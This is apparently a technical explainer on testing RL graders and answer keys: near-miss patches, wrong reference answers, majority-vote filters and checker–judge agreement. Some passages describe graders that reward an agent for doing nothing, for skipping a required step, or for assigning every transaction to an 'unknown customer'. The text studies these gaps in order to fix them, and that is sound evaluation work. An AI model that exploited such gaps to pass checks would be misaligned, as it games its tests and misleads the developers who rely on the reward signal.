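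Permanently discarding tasks whose reference solutions fail can remove whole subjects from the pool. Nie and colleagues ran the reference solutions to 400 problems from DS-1000, a collection of data-science programming problems, and 39 of the solutions failed their problems' tests. Most of the failures involved Matplotlib, TensorFlow or PyTorch, which are sensitive to the environment. They replaced the failed problems with others from the same library where they could, but the final set contained no TensorFlow problems.

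### What the check leaves open

The check shows that the full reward can be earned in this environment and that doing nothing doesn't earn it. The tests may still reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones. The check also provides little evidence about the grader's error rates on the policy's own attempts, because the policy rarely submits an empty patch or a copy of the gold patch.

Both errors are possible in the `average` example. A programmer could define a new error type with a clear message for empty lists. This resolves the issue, but the test fails because it requires a `ValueError`. Another programmer could catch every error inside the function and report each one as a `ValueError` about an empty list. This patch passes both tests, but if a list contains a word by mistake, the error message now wrongly says that the list is empty.

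In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often both errors remain in tests that coding agents write. They ran each agent's tests on 619 tasks, with an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task, and used the official tests to decide which patches were correct. Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the original code and passed on the gold patch for 59% of the tasks, but they also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one for only 9% of the tasks. This second standard is strict, but tests can fall far short of it. On a task from the web server Caddy, the agent's tests met the fail-before, pass-after condition but accepted only 49% of the correct patches and rejected only 66% of the incorrect ones. The tests required an error that the issue never mentions, and they did not check the order of network addresses, which the official tests do.

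These rates don't apply to tests that a project's own programmers wrote, but they are a warning for pipelines that generate tests automatically and validate them only against a reference solution.

The finding that 55% of the judged SWE-Gym tasks reject some correct fixes suggests that tests from real projects have similar problems. Badertdinov and colleagues had a model label tasks with any of three problems: tests that require names the task statement doesn't mention, tests that cover unrelated code, or statements that depend on outside web pages. In samples matched for language and size of change, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the unlabeled tasks at least once in three tries, but only 4% of the labeled ones. All of these tasks had passed the gold-patch check.

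### Near-misses and doing nothing

A developer can learn more by running the grader on additional attempts known to be correct or incorrect. Zhang, Bai and colleagues make such attempts by altering the reference solution. The grader should reject a near-miss, which lacks one step or has one value slightly changed. It should accept an equivalent, which adds something harmless, such as an extra read-only database query. On two benchmarks, the researchers also deleted checks from the grader to see whether the verdict on any attempt would change. If no verdict changes, the attempts are too weak to test the deleted check.

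The table shows how many tasks accepted a wrong attempt. It leaves out tasks whose reference solution failed in the researchers' environment.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Wrong attempt | Tasks that accepted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 106 | gold patch with one part removed | 36 |
| tau2-bench, customer service | 146 | reference with a step missing or a value changed | 33 |
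| tau2-bench | 146 | nothing done | 23 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 131 | gold patch with one added line removed | none, apart from two unstable tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | shortened reference script or damaged output | 6 |
| TB-Science, scientific computing | 39 | shortened reference script or damaged output | 3 |

The result for DeepSWE is the most surprising, because its developers wrote the tests by hand to accept any implementation with the requested behaviour. Zhang, Bai and colleagues consider these tests the strongest official graders they examined. The researchers removed one hunk (a separate block of changes) at a time from the gold patches, and on 36 tasks at least one of the resulting patches still received full marks. The `average` task would have this fault if its gold patch also corrected a `median` function that no test covers.

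Some of the 36 may be harmless. When the researchers removed single lines instead, an altered patch got full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of them the missing line was only a comment or documentation. Removing a whole hunk can also leave the program's behaviour unchanged. On Terminal-Bench, where people reviewed each case, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions, and 34 of those 44 met every requirement. A near-miss that passes is therefore a reason to inspect the task, but it doesn't prove that the task is faulty.

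In tau2-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a bank, and the grader mainly compares the final database with the one that the reference solution produces. On the 33 tasks where the grader accepted at least one near-miss, it rejected 53% of the near-misses on average, so a policy that skipped a required step on these tasks would often be rewarded.

On 24 other tau2-bench tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, as can happen when the agent should refuse a request. An agent that does nothing therefore passes the database comparison, and on 23 of these tasks it gets full marks because there is no other check. A fail-before check would flag all 23, but dropping them would remove tasks in which the right decision is to change nothing, and the policy might then learn to act too readily. Checking what the agent tells the customer would be better than dropping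 the tasks.

Near-misses are also a limited test, because they resemble the reference solution and a policy's mistakes may not. The tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected the shortened gold patches, yet Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found 26 of its 500 tasks accepted wrong patches. Equivalents are even less informative. No tau2-bench task rejected one, but adding a read-only query barely changes a solution, so this result is weak evidence about whether the grader would accept a different approach.

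Reading the grader's code can suggest less predictable wrong attempts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried this on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. They had a model read each grader and propose errors the grader would miss or correct work it would reject. They then ran the proposals they could test and confirmed a fault on 27 of 82 tasks. One grader, for a data-processing task, compares only five totals, so it gives full marks to a solution that assigns every transaction to an "unknown customer".

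### Running reference answers outside code repositories

The same approach applies to other tasks with a known solution. BIRD is a set of questions that a model answers by writing database queries. Nie and colleagues ran the reference queries and had a model audit each question. The audit rejected a question if its reference query failed to run, if the hint contradicted the question, or if the query omitted or added a condition. An earlier, stricter version of the audit had rejected 60% of a sample that people had audited. Systems solved the rejected questions as often as the accepted ones, so the researchers concluded that this version could not identify bad questions and made the audit less strict.

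For competitive programming problems, Nie and colleagues checked only that each problem had tests. This doesn't show that any solution passes them.

A passing reference query is also weaker evidence than a passing gold patch. The usual grader for database questions compares the result of the model's query with the result of the reference query, so the reference passes by definition, even if it answers the wrong question. The same is true of mathematics problems graded against an answer key. Running the known answer can't reveal a wrong key, because the grader uses that key to decide which answers are right. It can still reveal a faulty grader. On 25 of the 500 MCP-Atlas tasks, the judge didn't give full marks to the reference answer's own wording.

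## Wrong reference answers in mathematics and reasoning data

If a problem's reference answer is simply wrong, the grader rejects every correct attempt, so the false-negative rate b is 1. The earlier formula for the pass rate, q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, then becomes

q = (1 − p)a

Here p is the policy's true success rate and a is the chance that a wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer as the key. The pass rate falls as the policy gets better at the problem. It is zero if the policy never gives the key's wrong answer, but it can be high if that answer is a common mistake.

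### How wrong answers get into the data

Many faulty problems were sound before someone copied them from a web page or a question bank. A geometry question may lose its figure, or a two-part question may be copied with the answer to only one part. In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) started with 1.78 million questions from a tutoring company to train a model for Indian entrance examinations. They discarded questions with images, which a text-only model can't see, and questions whose mathematical notation failed to compile. They also removed questions on unrelated subjects and those that a language model judged to lack necessary information. These steps removed about 24% of the questions before the researchers had checked any answers. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral AI, describes removing proofs and multi-part problems because their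 correctness is hard to verify.

An answer key can also be incomplete. If a problem asks for a positive integer below 10 whose square exceeds 50, both 8 and 9 are right, but the key may list only 8. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found incomplete keys for 9% of a set of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had supposedly got wrong.

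Other errors come from models that write problems and solutions. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, build long arithmetic problems one step at a time. In their example, the answer to the first problem is that Jack has 4 pens. The model then adds that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack and asks how many Jill has, so the new answer is 12. The combined problem doesn't state the 4, so the solver has to work it out. If the first answer had mistakenly been 5, the new reference answer would be 15, and the error would carry into every later step. With a 2% chance of error at each step, a five-step problem would have a wrong answer about 10% of the time. Patel and colleagues therefore check each step separately.

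Experts make mistakes too, especially when they try to write questions that models can't answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, includes a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, a synthetic element of which laboratories have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse, a research organisation, objected that oganesson may not count as a noble gas, because it is probably a solid and may not be chemically inert.

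Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, attributes the benchmark's errors to its selection rule, which admitted only questions that leading models failed. Such a rule concentrates errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong reference answers, which no model reproduces, and the models solve 80% of the others. The rule keeps all 30 faulty questions but only 194 sound ones, so the share of wrong answers rises from 3% to 13%. If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, the share rises to 38%. A training filter that removes easy problems has the same effect, and the effect grows as the model improves.

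### Measured error rates

The older audits concern test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used sets of images, text and audio. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels, and crowd workers who reviewed the flags confirmed 51% of them, which implied an average error rate of at least 3.3%. Gema and colleagues (2024) had people recheck 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.5% contained an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

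In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from fifteen benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous ones. Their GSM8K-Platinum revises the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They manually reviewed the 219 questions where at least one of several strong models disagreed with the reference answer. They removed 110, mostly for ambiguity, corrected the answers to 10, and found nothing wrong with the other 99.

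FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. An agent searched the scientific literature for evidence on each answer, and independent experts also took part. According to Ríos, published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about half, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the benchmark's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the benchmark, later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%. Part of the dispute is about what counts as an error, because a paper that contradicts an answer may itself be wrong or concern slightly different conditions.

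FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026, and Epoch believed most of these flags were valid. Epoch released a corrected version in June, after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of problems had errors that needed attention. A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. The revision also changed problem statements and grading procedures, so 42% is not the share of problems with wrong reference answers.

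The highest rate is in BIRD, the set of questions that a model answers with database queries. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 of its training questions and corrected 372 (62%). For each question, an author proposed corrections and a second author verified them.

| Data | Items covered | How reviewers looked for errors | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 | People rechecked every item | 6.5% (estimate for the whole set) |
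| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | People rechecked items on which a model disagreed with the key | 9%, mostly ambiguous |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | 321 | Literature search by an agent, with experts | about 30%, or 18% by Scale AI's own check |
| FrontierMath | 350 | AI-assisted review, then human review | 42%, including faults in statements and grading |
| BIRD training set | 600 | Two authors checked each item | 62% |

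These rates measure different quantities, but the differences between them are too large to come only from definitions. Errors are common where checking an answer takes hours or a question has several reasonable readings. The GSM8K figure is also low partly because the method would have missed any wrong answer that every model reproduced.

Less is known about the large sets that developers train on. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) checks sixteen open collections of mathematics problems, including versions of NuminaMath, Big-Math and DAPO-Math-17k, for overlap with benchmarks but not for wrong answers. The collections contain 1.67 million items but only 1.2 million distinct problem texts. Many problems therefore appear in several collections, and errors in the original source may have been copied with them.

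### Finding wrong answers by comparing them with a model's

Nobody can recheck a million answers by hand, so developers compare the key with what models answer. The *Magistral* developers combined this comparison with difficulty filtering:

1. They sampled 16 solutions per problem from an existing model, Mistral Large 2, and removed problems that it never solved or solved too often.
2. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems, to use only for filtering.
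3. They returned to the whole original set, sampled 16 solutions per problem from this stronger model, and again removed the easiest problems and those it never solved.
4. They removed problems on which a majority of the samples gave the same answer and that answer differed from the reference.

The second pass was necessary because the weaker model would have discarded many hard but sound problems as unsolvable. Checks of format and completeness cut the pool from 699,000 problems to 501,000, and later filtering cut it to 38,000. The last figure combines removals for difficulty and disagreement, so it can't be used to estimate how many answers were wrong.

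Step 3 has already removed every problem on which no sample matched the key, including most problems whose key is an arbitrary wrong answer. The majority rule in step 4 therefore catches only the remaining problems on which one to seven of the 16 samples matched the key and at least nine agreed on a different answer.

The rule can also remove sound problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses questions with two possible answers, where the model's most common answer is wrong whenever the model is right less than half the time. If the model is right 30% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least nine of 16 samples agree on the wrong answer, and this chance rises with more samples. When a problem has many possible answers, wrong attempts usually differ from each other, so the rule keeps a hard problem unless more than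 half of the attempts give the same wrong answer. The *Magistral* developers rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones to make them harder and easier to verify, which should also have reduced this risk.

On hard problems, a model's most common answer is an unreliable check on the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model's most common answer was wrong on 26% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and on 73% of those in AIME 2024. A filter that discarded every problem where the most common answer differed from the reference answer would have removed 22 of the 30 AIME problems, even though their reference answers are reliable. Requiring more than half of the samples to agree on an answer is more cautious, because the most common answer to a hard problem may come from only a few samples.

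Rastogi and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule and kept a question if any attempt matched its reference answer. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, solved each question, and a second model judged whether the final answer agreed with the reference. The first attempt verified about 80% of the questions. Four more attempts at each remaining question verified another 8% of the total, and sixteen more verified another 4%. In all, 1.25 million of the 1.36 million questions were kept.

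This any-match rule keeps hard questions that the model answers correctly only once in up to 21 attempts, but one match is also enough to keep a question with a wrong key. If 5% of the model's attempts at a question make the same mistake as the key, the chance of at least one match in 21 attempts is 66%. If the judge wrongly approves 1% of mismatched answers, that alone gives a question with a wrong key a 19% chance of acceptance. The risk is greatest for multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong answers. Later difficulty filtering can concentrate the remaining errors. Rastogi and colleagues held back questions that their starting model had failed in all four attempts until the last phase of training, and these would probably include any question accepted because one attempt happened to match its wrong key.

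Patel and colleagues use a stricter rule, discarding a generated step if any of several models disagrees with its answer. If three models are each right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes, the rule discards 14% of correct steps. That loss is acceptable when each step is easy and a generator can produce more, but on hard competition problems the rule would remove nearly everything worth training on.

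| Rule | Keeps an item if | Sound items it loses | Faulty items it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any match (Rastogi and colleagues) | at least one attempt matches the key | those the model never solves | those whose error the model makes even occasionally |
| No contrary majority (*Magistral*) | no other answer gets most of the samples | those with one very common mistake | those whose error the model usually makes, or on which its answers scatter |
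| All match (Patel and colleagues) | every checking model agrees with the key | those any model gets wrong | those whose error all the models share |

None of the rules catches an error that the models share with the answer key, and adding models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) makes the same point about older classifiers, for which a majority vote is no better than one classifier if they all fail on the same items.

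The audits give some idea of how often a disagreement means that the answer key is wrong. On GSM8K, 120 of the 219 disputed questions (55%) were faulty, close to the 51% that Northcutt and colleagues found. Zhu and Kang found a much lower rate with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Only 16.4% of its answers that a training set had marked wrong were right, and in some of those cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. A developer who discards every disputed problem without review may therefore lose about one sound problem for each faulty one with strong models, and about five with a weak one. Agreement among many samples should improve these odds, but *Magistral* includes no manual check of the discarded problems.

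Comparing the pass rates of a strong and a weak model can help reveal wrong reference answers, since the strong model may pass a wrongly keyed problem less often. Test designers compare strong and weak examinees for the same reason. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a filter based on the pass rates of two such models and attributes some suspicious results to wrong reference answers. The researchers suspect that the weak model had seen the flawed questions in earlier training and memorised their answers.

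The idea that persistent failure points to a bad label is older than reinforcement learning on language models. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability that a classifier gave to each example's label after every pass through the training data. They then mapped the examples by the average of these probabilities and how much they varied. Examples with a low average and little variation, which they called hard to learn, were often mislabelled. When they changed the labels of some easy examples and trained again, most of these examples moved into the hard-to-learn region. The examples whose probabilities varied most were the most useful for performance on new kinds of data, which is similar to the argument for learnability. But the hard-to-learn region also contained difficult examples with correct labels, so the map could only help choose which ones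 to inspect.

### What wrong answers do to the policy

A wrong reference answer mostly wastes compute if the policy never produces that answer, and reinforces the mistake if it does. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used a model's most common answer to each problem as the reference. At first only 37% of these reference answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong attempts didn't match the wrong reference and so correctly received no reward.

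Among wrong keys that the policy does match, some do more harm than others. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm by how far the wrong key shifts the advantages in a group. Suppose five of eight attempts give the wrong answer in the key and the other three are correct. The five get an advantage of +0.77 and the three get −1.29. With the right key, these signs would be reversed. If the other three were also wrong, the right key would produce no update, and the shift would be half as large. A wrong key is therefore most harmful on a problem the policy can already solve some of the time. When Wang and colleagues could correct only a limited number of keys, choosing those with the largest shift improved the policy more than the other methods they tried.

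They also trained three Qwen3 models on answer keys taken from the models' own majority answers. Accuracy rose and then collapsed, and the share of correct keys fell before the collapse. When they left out the problems with wrong keys, training remained stable. The keys changed with the policy, so errors could compound more than they can with a fixed answer key.

A pass-rate filter that requires at least one pass removes wrong reference answers that the policy never matches, but it keeps the ones the policy sometimes matches, which are more harmful. The majority rule in *Magistral* is useful because it removes some of the remaining wrong answers.

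Zhu and Kang tested the harmful kind. They started with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to problems in the DeepScaleR collection. They removed any that were actually right, using GPT-5 Pro to find every valid answer and a second model to check equivalence. A final sample of 100 contained no right answers. They then trained the same model with GRPO on the remaining 12,769 problems, using the wrong answers as reference answers, and compared it with a model trained on correct ones. The model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another school competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

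During training, the model earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong reference answers than from correct ones, because it already tended to make those mistakes. Its answers became less varied, and when given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. The loss grew with the share of wrong reference answers, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

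One of their results suggests that unmatched keys aren't always harmless. When the keys were random integers from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. Attempts should seldom match such a key, but GRPO gives a large advantage to the only passing attempt in a group, so a few lucky guesses may have strongly influenced training.

These findings conflict with an earlier experiment by Shao and colleagues (2025), which used the same set of wrong answers before Zhu and Kang cleaned it. Training on that set gave a MATH-500 score within 5 points of training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang attribute the conflict to the 16.4% of supposedly wrong answers that were right, but that probably explains only part of it. If the drop in score is roughly proportional to the share of wrong answers, removing the right ones should have increased the drop by about 1.5 points,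 but the drops in the two experiments differ by about 4 points.

Shao and colleagues also rewarded attempts at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. One explanation is that GRPO's clipping favours behaviour the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the benchmark was in the model's training data, since Qwen could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A third group reports gains on other models too and considers the clipping effect too small to matter. Whatever the cause, an improvement on an old benchmark is not good evidence that the rewards were correct.

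Randomly reversed rewards differ from wrong answer keys. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. A Llama model, however, collapsed at 30%. If errors are random, a developer can try to correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b), where a is the verifier's false positive rate and b is its false negative rate. Epidemiologists apply the same correction to imperfect tests. The paper also proposes a version that needs only b. Both versions worked well when the researchers added random errors.

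The correction assumes that every problem has the same error rates, but b is 1 on a problem with a wrong key and close to 0 on most others. Zhu and Kang made half of the keys wrong and gave the second version the true error rate, but it did not consistently beat plain GRPO. Neither did dynamic sampling or the other algorithm changes they tried, and every method remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind plain GRPO with correct keys.

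They repeated the comparison with natural errors by training five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected version of the 600 BIRD questions. To keep errors in the benchmark from distorting the result, they tested the models on a separate set of questions that others had corrected. The models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. This is better evidence about real data than the experiments with artificial errors, but 62% of the original questions were faulty. Training on a pool with a tenth of its answers wrong may lower scores much less, as in the mathematics experiment, where the loss was only 1.5 points and took repeated runs to confirm.

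## Agreement between rule-based checkers and model judges

A developer can test a grader by scoring the same attempts with a second grader and checking where their verdicts differ. The two graders are usually a rule-based checker and a model judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is equivalent to the reference answer.

### Agreement and correctness

Raw agreement is the share of attempts on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high for a trivial reason. Most attempts at hard tasks fail, so two graders that reject nearly everything agree on nearly everything, even if they never accept the same attempt. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

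κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader kept its acceptance rate but gave its verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance. The table shows the calculation for two invented sets of 100 attempts.

| | Hard tasks | Moderate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 2 | 46 |
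| Only the checker accepts | 3 | 4 |
| Only the judge accepts | 5 | 4 |
| Both reject | 90 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

On the hard tasks, the checker accepts 5% of attempts and the judge accepts 7%, so by chance they would agree on 0.05 × 0.07 + 0.95 × 0.93 = 88.7% of attempts. Their raw agreement of 92% is only about 3 points higher.

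Careful human labelers don't agree perfectly either. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two groups of people independently judged 2,458 pairs, each consisting of an AI agent's output and a written criterion, to decide whether the output met the criterion. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.81. Where they disagreed, people rechecked the evidence to settle the final label.

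Two graders can agree and both be wrong. If the answer key is wrong, a checker rejects the correct answer, and so does a judge that follows its instructions and compares the answer with the key. Kappa also doesn't show which way the graders disagree, so a low value could come from a strict checker or a lenient judge. A developer who wants to find the fault needs all four counts (both accept, both reject, only the checker accepts, only the judge accepts).

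### The four outcomes for one attempt

| Checker | Judge | Usual meaning | What may be wrong with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | The attempt is correct | Probably nothing, unless both graders share an error |
| rejects | accepts | The answer is right but in an unexpected form, or the judge is lenient | Format problem |
| accepts | rejects | The checker is lenient, or the judge is too strict | Loose tolerance or matching rule |
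| rejects | rejects | The attempt is wrong | Wrong reference or ambiguous question, if strong models keep failing |

When a rule-based checker rejects an answer that a model judge accepts, the cause is often punctuation. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and ran four common checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two configurations of the Math-Verify library disagreed on 49.9% of them. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default configuration's failures, and a full stop after the expression could be enough to cause one. Models don't produce such variants at the rates in this test, so these percentages don't measure how often the checkers make errors in a training run.

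A judge can also catch a checker that is too lenient. One of the checkers mentioned earlier allows a relative error of 0.01%. This is harmless for small numbers, but it makes the checker accept off-by-one answers from 10,000 upward, such as 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. The other three checkers in Xin's test rejected every off-by-one answer.

Acceptance by both graders is the most reassuring outcome, but both can make the same mistake on a question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *CompassVerifier* that software and language models usually accept any formula equal to the reference, which is wrong if the task was to simplify an expression. For example, if a question asks for the simplest form of 12/36, the answer 12/36 should fail even though it equals the reference, 1/3.

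When both graders reject an attempt, the attempt is usually wrong. Joint rejections are evidence about the task only when they recur, for instance when several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key. The graders can't determine which answer is right in that case, because both assume the key is correct.

### Consensus and majority filters

*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* presents a theory of how several fallible classifiers can vote on whether to discard an example. Each classifier learns from one part of a dataset, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags any example whose given label differs from its prediction. A majority filter discards examples that more than half of the classifiers flag, and a consensus filter discards only those that all of them flag.

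Either filter can make two errors, which are to discard a sound item and to keep a faulty one. Let d_i be the chance that classifier i objects to a sound item, and k_i the chance that it fails to object to a faulty one. If the classifiers err independently, a consensus filter of m classifiers has these error rates:

chance of discarding a sound item = d_1 × d_2 × … × d_m

chance of keeping a faulty item = 1 − (1 − k_1)(1 − k_2)…(1 − k_m)

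If an item is discarded only when every classifier rejects it, independent errors make it less likely that a sound item is discarded, because all the classifiers must be wrong at once. They also make it more likely that a faulty item is kept, since one classifier missing the fault is enough to keep it. The table applies the theory to three graders that each wrongly reject 5% of sound items and wrongly accept 5% of faulty ones. It also includes Patel and colleagues' rule, which discards an item if any grader objects.

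| Discard an item if | Sound items discarded | Faulty items kept | Either error, if the graders' errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| any grader objects | 14.3% | 0.01% | 5% |
| most graders object | 0.7% | 0.7% | 5% |
| all graders object | 0.01% | 14.3% | 5% |

The same arithmetic applies to two graders that score attempts. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of attempts. If their errors coincide, both are wrong on 5%. Between these extremes, the share is e² + ρe(1 − e), where e is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between the errors, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 2.6%. Raw agreement rises with the correlation, from 90.5% when the errors are independent to 100% when they coincide, although neither grader has become more accurate. Very high agreement can therefore mean that the second grader makes the same errors as the first.

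In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers swapped labels between easily confused classes of land cover, such as grassland and wooded grassland, in satellite data. With 14% of the training labels wrong, a decision tree was 75.9% accurate without a filter, 82.8% with a consensus filter and 83.5% with a majority filter. With the original labels, the figures were 85.6%, 85.5% and 84.7%. The differences between the two filters are within the variation between runs, but both clearly improved accuracy when labels had been swapped. The paper recommends consensus filters when data is scarce and majority filters when it is plentiful. The researchers chose the wrong labels at random, so the errors were unrelated to the classifiers, which is the favourable case for filtering. The paper also warns that a correctly labelled exception to a general rule looks just like an error. An unusual correct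 solution to a hard task is such an exception.

### How far graders share their errors

Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of three strong judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the judges' errors overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. The paper calls this overlap surprisingly low and concludes that most errors come from the individual judge rather than the difficulty of the criterion.

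Although the overlap is low, the judges' errors are still far from independent. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a portion of all the errors either makes, independent errors at these judges' accuracy would overlap by only about 4% on reports and 7% on coding sessions, so the measured overlap is three to four times as large. Gupta and Joshi cite a stronger result, that nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

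Repeated votes by a single judge help even less. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit came within three to five votes, because voting removes random variation but leaves the mistakes the judge makes every time. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 erred on the strict side, often treating optional conditions as requirements, while the other two judges sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one. The number of disagreements in a pool therefore depends partly on which judge the developer chooses.

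It is better to pair a model judge with a rule-based checker than with a second judge, because the checker fails for different reasons. *From Accuracy to Robustness*, as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, found that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, the answer is right at least 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% in general science. Judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In Cai and colleagues' experiment on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

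These rates show why a disagreement between the checker and the judge doesn't establish which is right. If half of the attempts are correct and the errors are independent, the checker would reject and that judge would accept about 21% of all attempts, and only a fifth of those would be correct. With a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of correct attempts and wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect ones, two thirds of the attempts it accepts and the checker rejects would be correct.

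### How many rejected answers are right

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest count of a checker's false negatives. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of the over 250,000 mathematics problems in Big-Math four times. Among the answers that the model had put in a box as instructed, a widely used checker, Prime Verifier, rejected roughly 226,000. Two model judges reviewed these rejected answers, and an answer counted as correct only if both judges accepted it. By this rule, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. The most frequent cause of these false negatives was ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

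The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the 38% as a share of all the model's responses. The correct share of those roughly one million responses is closer to 9%. The count itself looks sound, since a manual check of 200 answers that both judges had accepted found one mistake. That check can't detect correct answers that a judge wrongly rejected, so the true number may be higher.

The same errors appeared during training. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO on 5,000 difficult problems, and by the end the checker had rejected at least one correct attempt on about half of the problems. Early in one run, the checker found no correct attempt in 50% of the groups of eight attempts, while the judges found none in only 35%. The 15% of groups where only the judges found a correct attempt gave GRPO no learning signal, even though the policy had solved the problem at least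 once. The researchers had selected problems with low pass rates, which probably made this worse, since the checker's errors can cause a low pass rate.

Rule-based checkers and model judges disagree more in physics, where answers carry units and constants. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 6,720 answers to parts of olympiad problems with a rule-based checker and passed everything it rejected to a model judge. The checker accepted 739 answers and the judge accepted 1,753 of the remaining 5,981, so the checker alone found 30% of the answers that the full procedure accepted. The two graders agreed on nearly all multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They disagreed mostly on equations, intervals, numerical values, short phrases and answers with several parts.

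The 30% depends on two assumptions. First, Chen and colleagues assumed that the judge would have accepted all 739 answers that the checker accepted, although the judge was not given them. On that assumption, raw agreement is 74% and kappa is 0.35. Second, the 30% is accurate only if every answer the judge accepted was correct. If the judge accepted a tenth of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones, the checker would have accepted about 37% of the correct answers.

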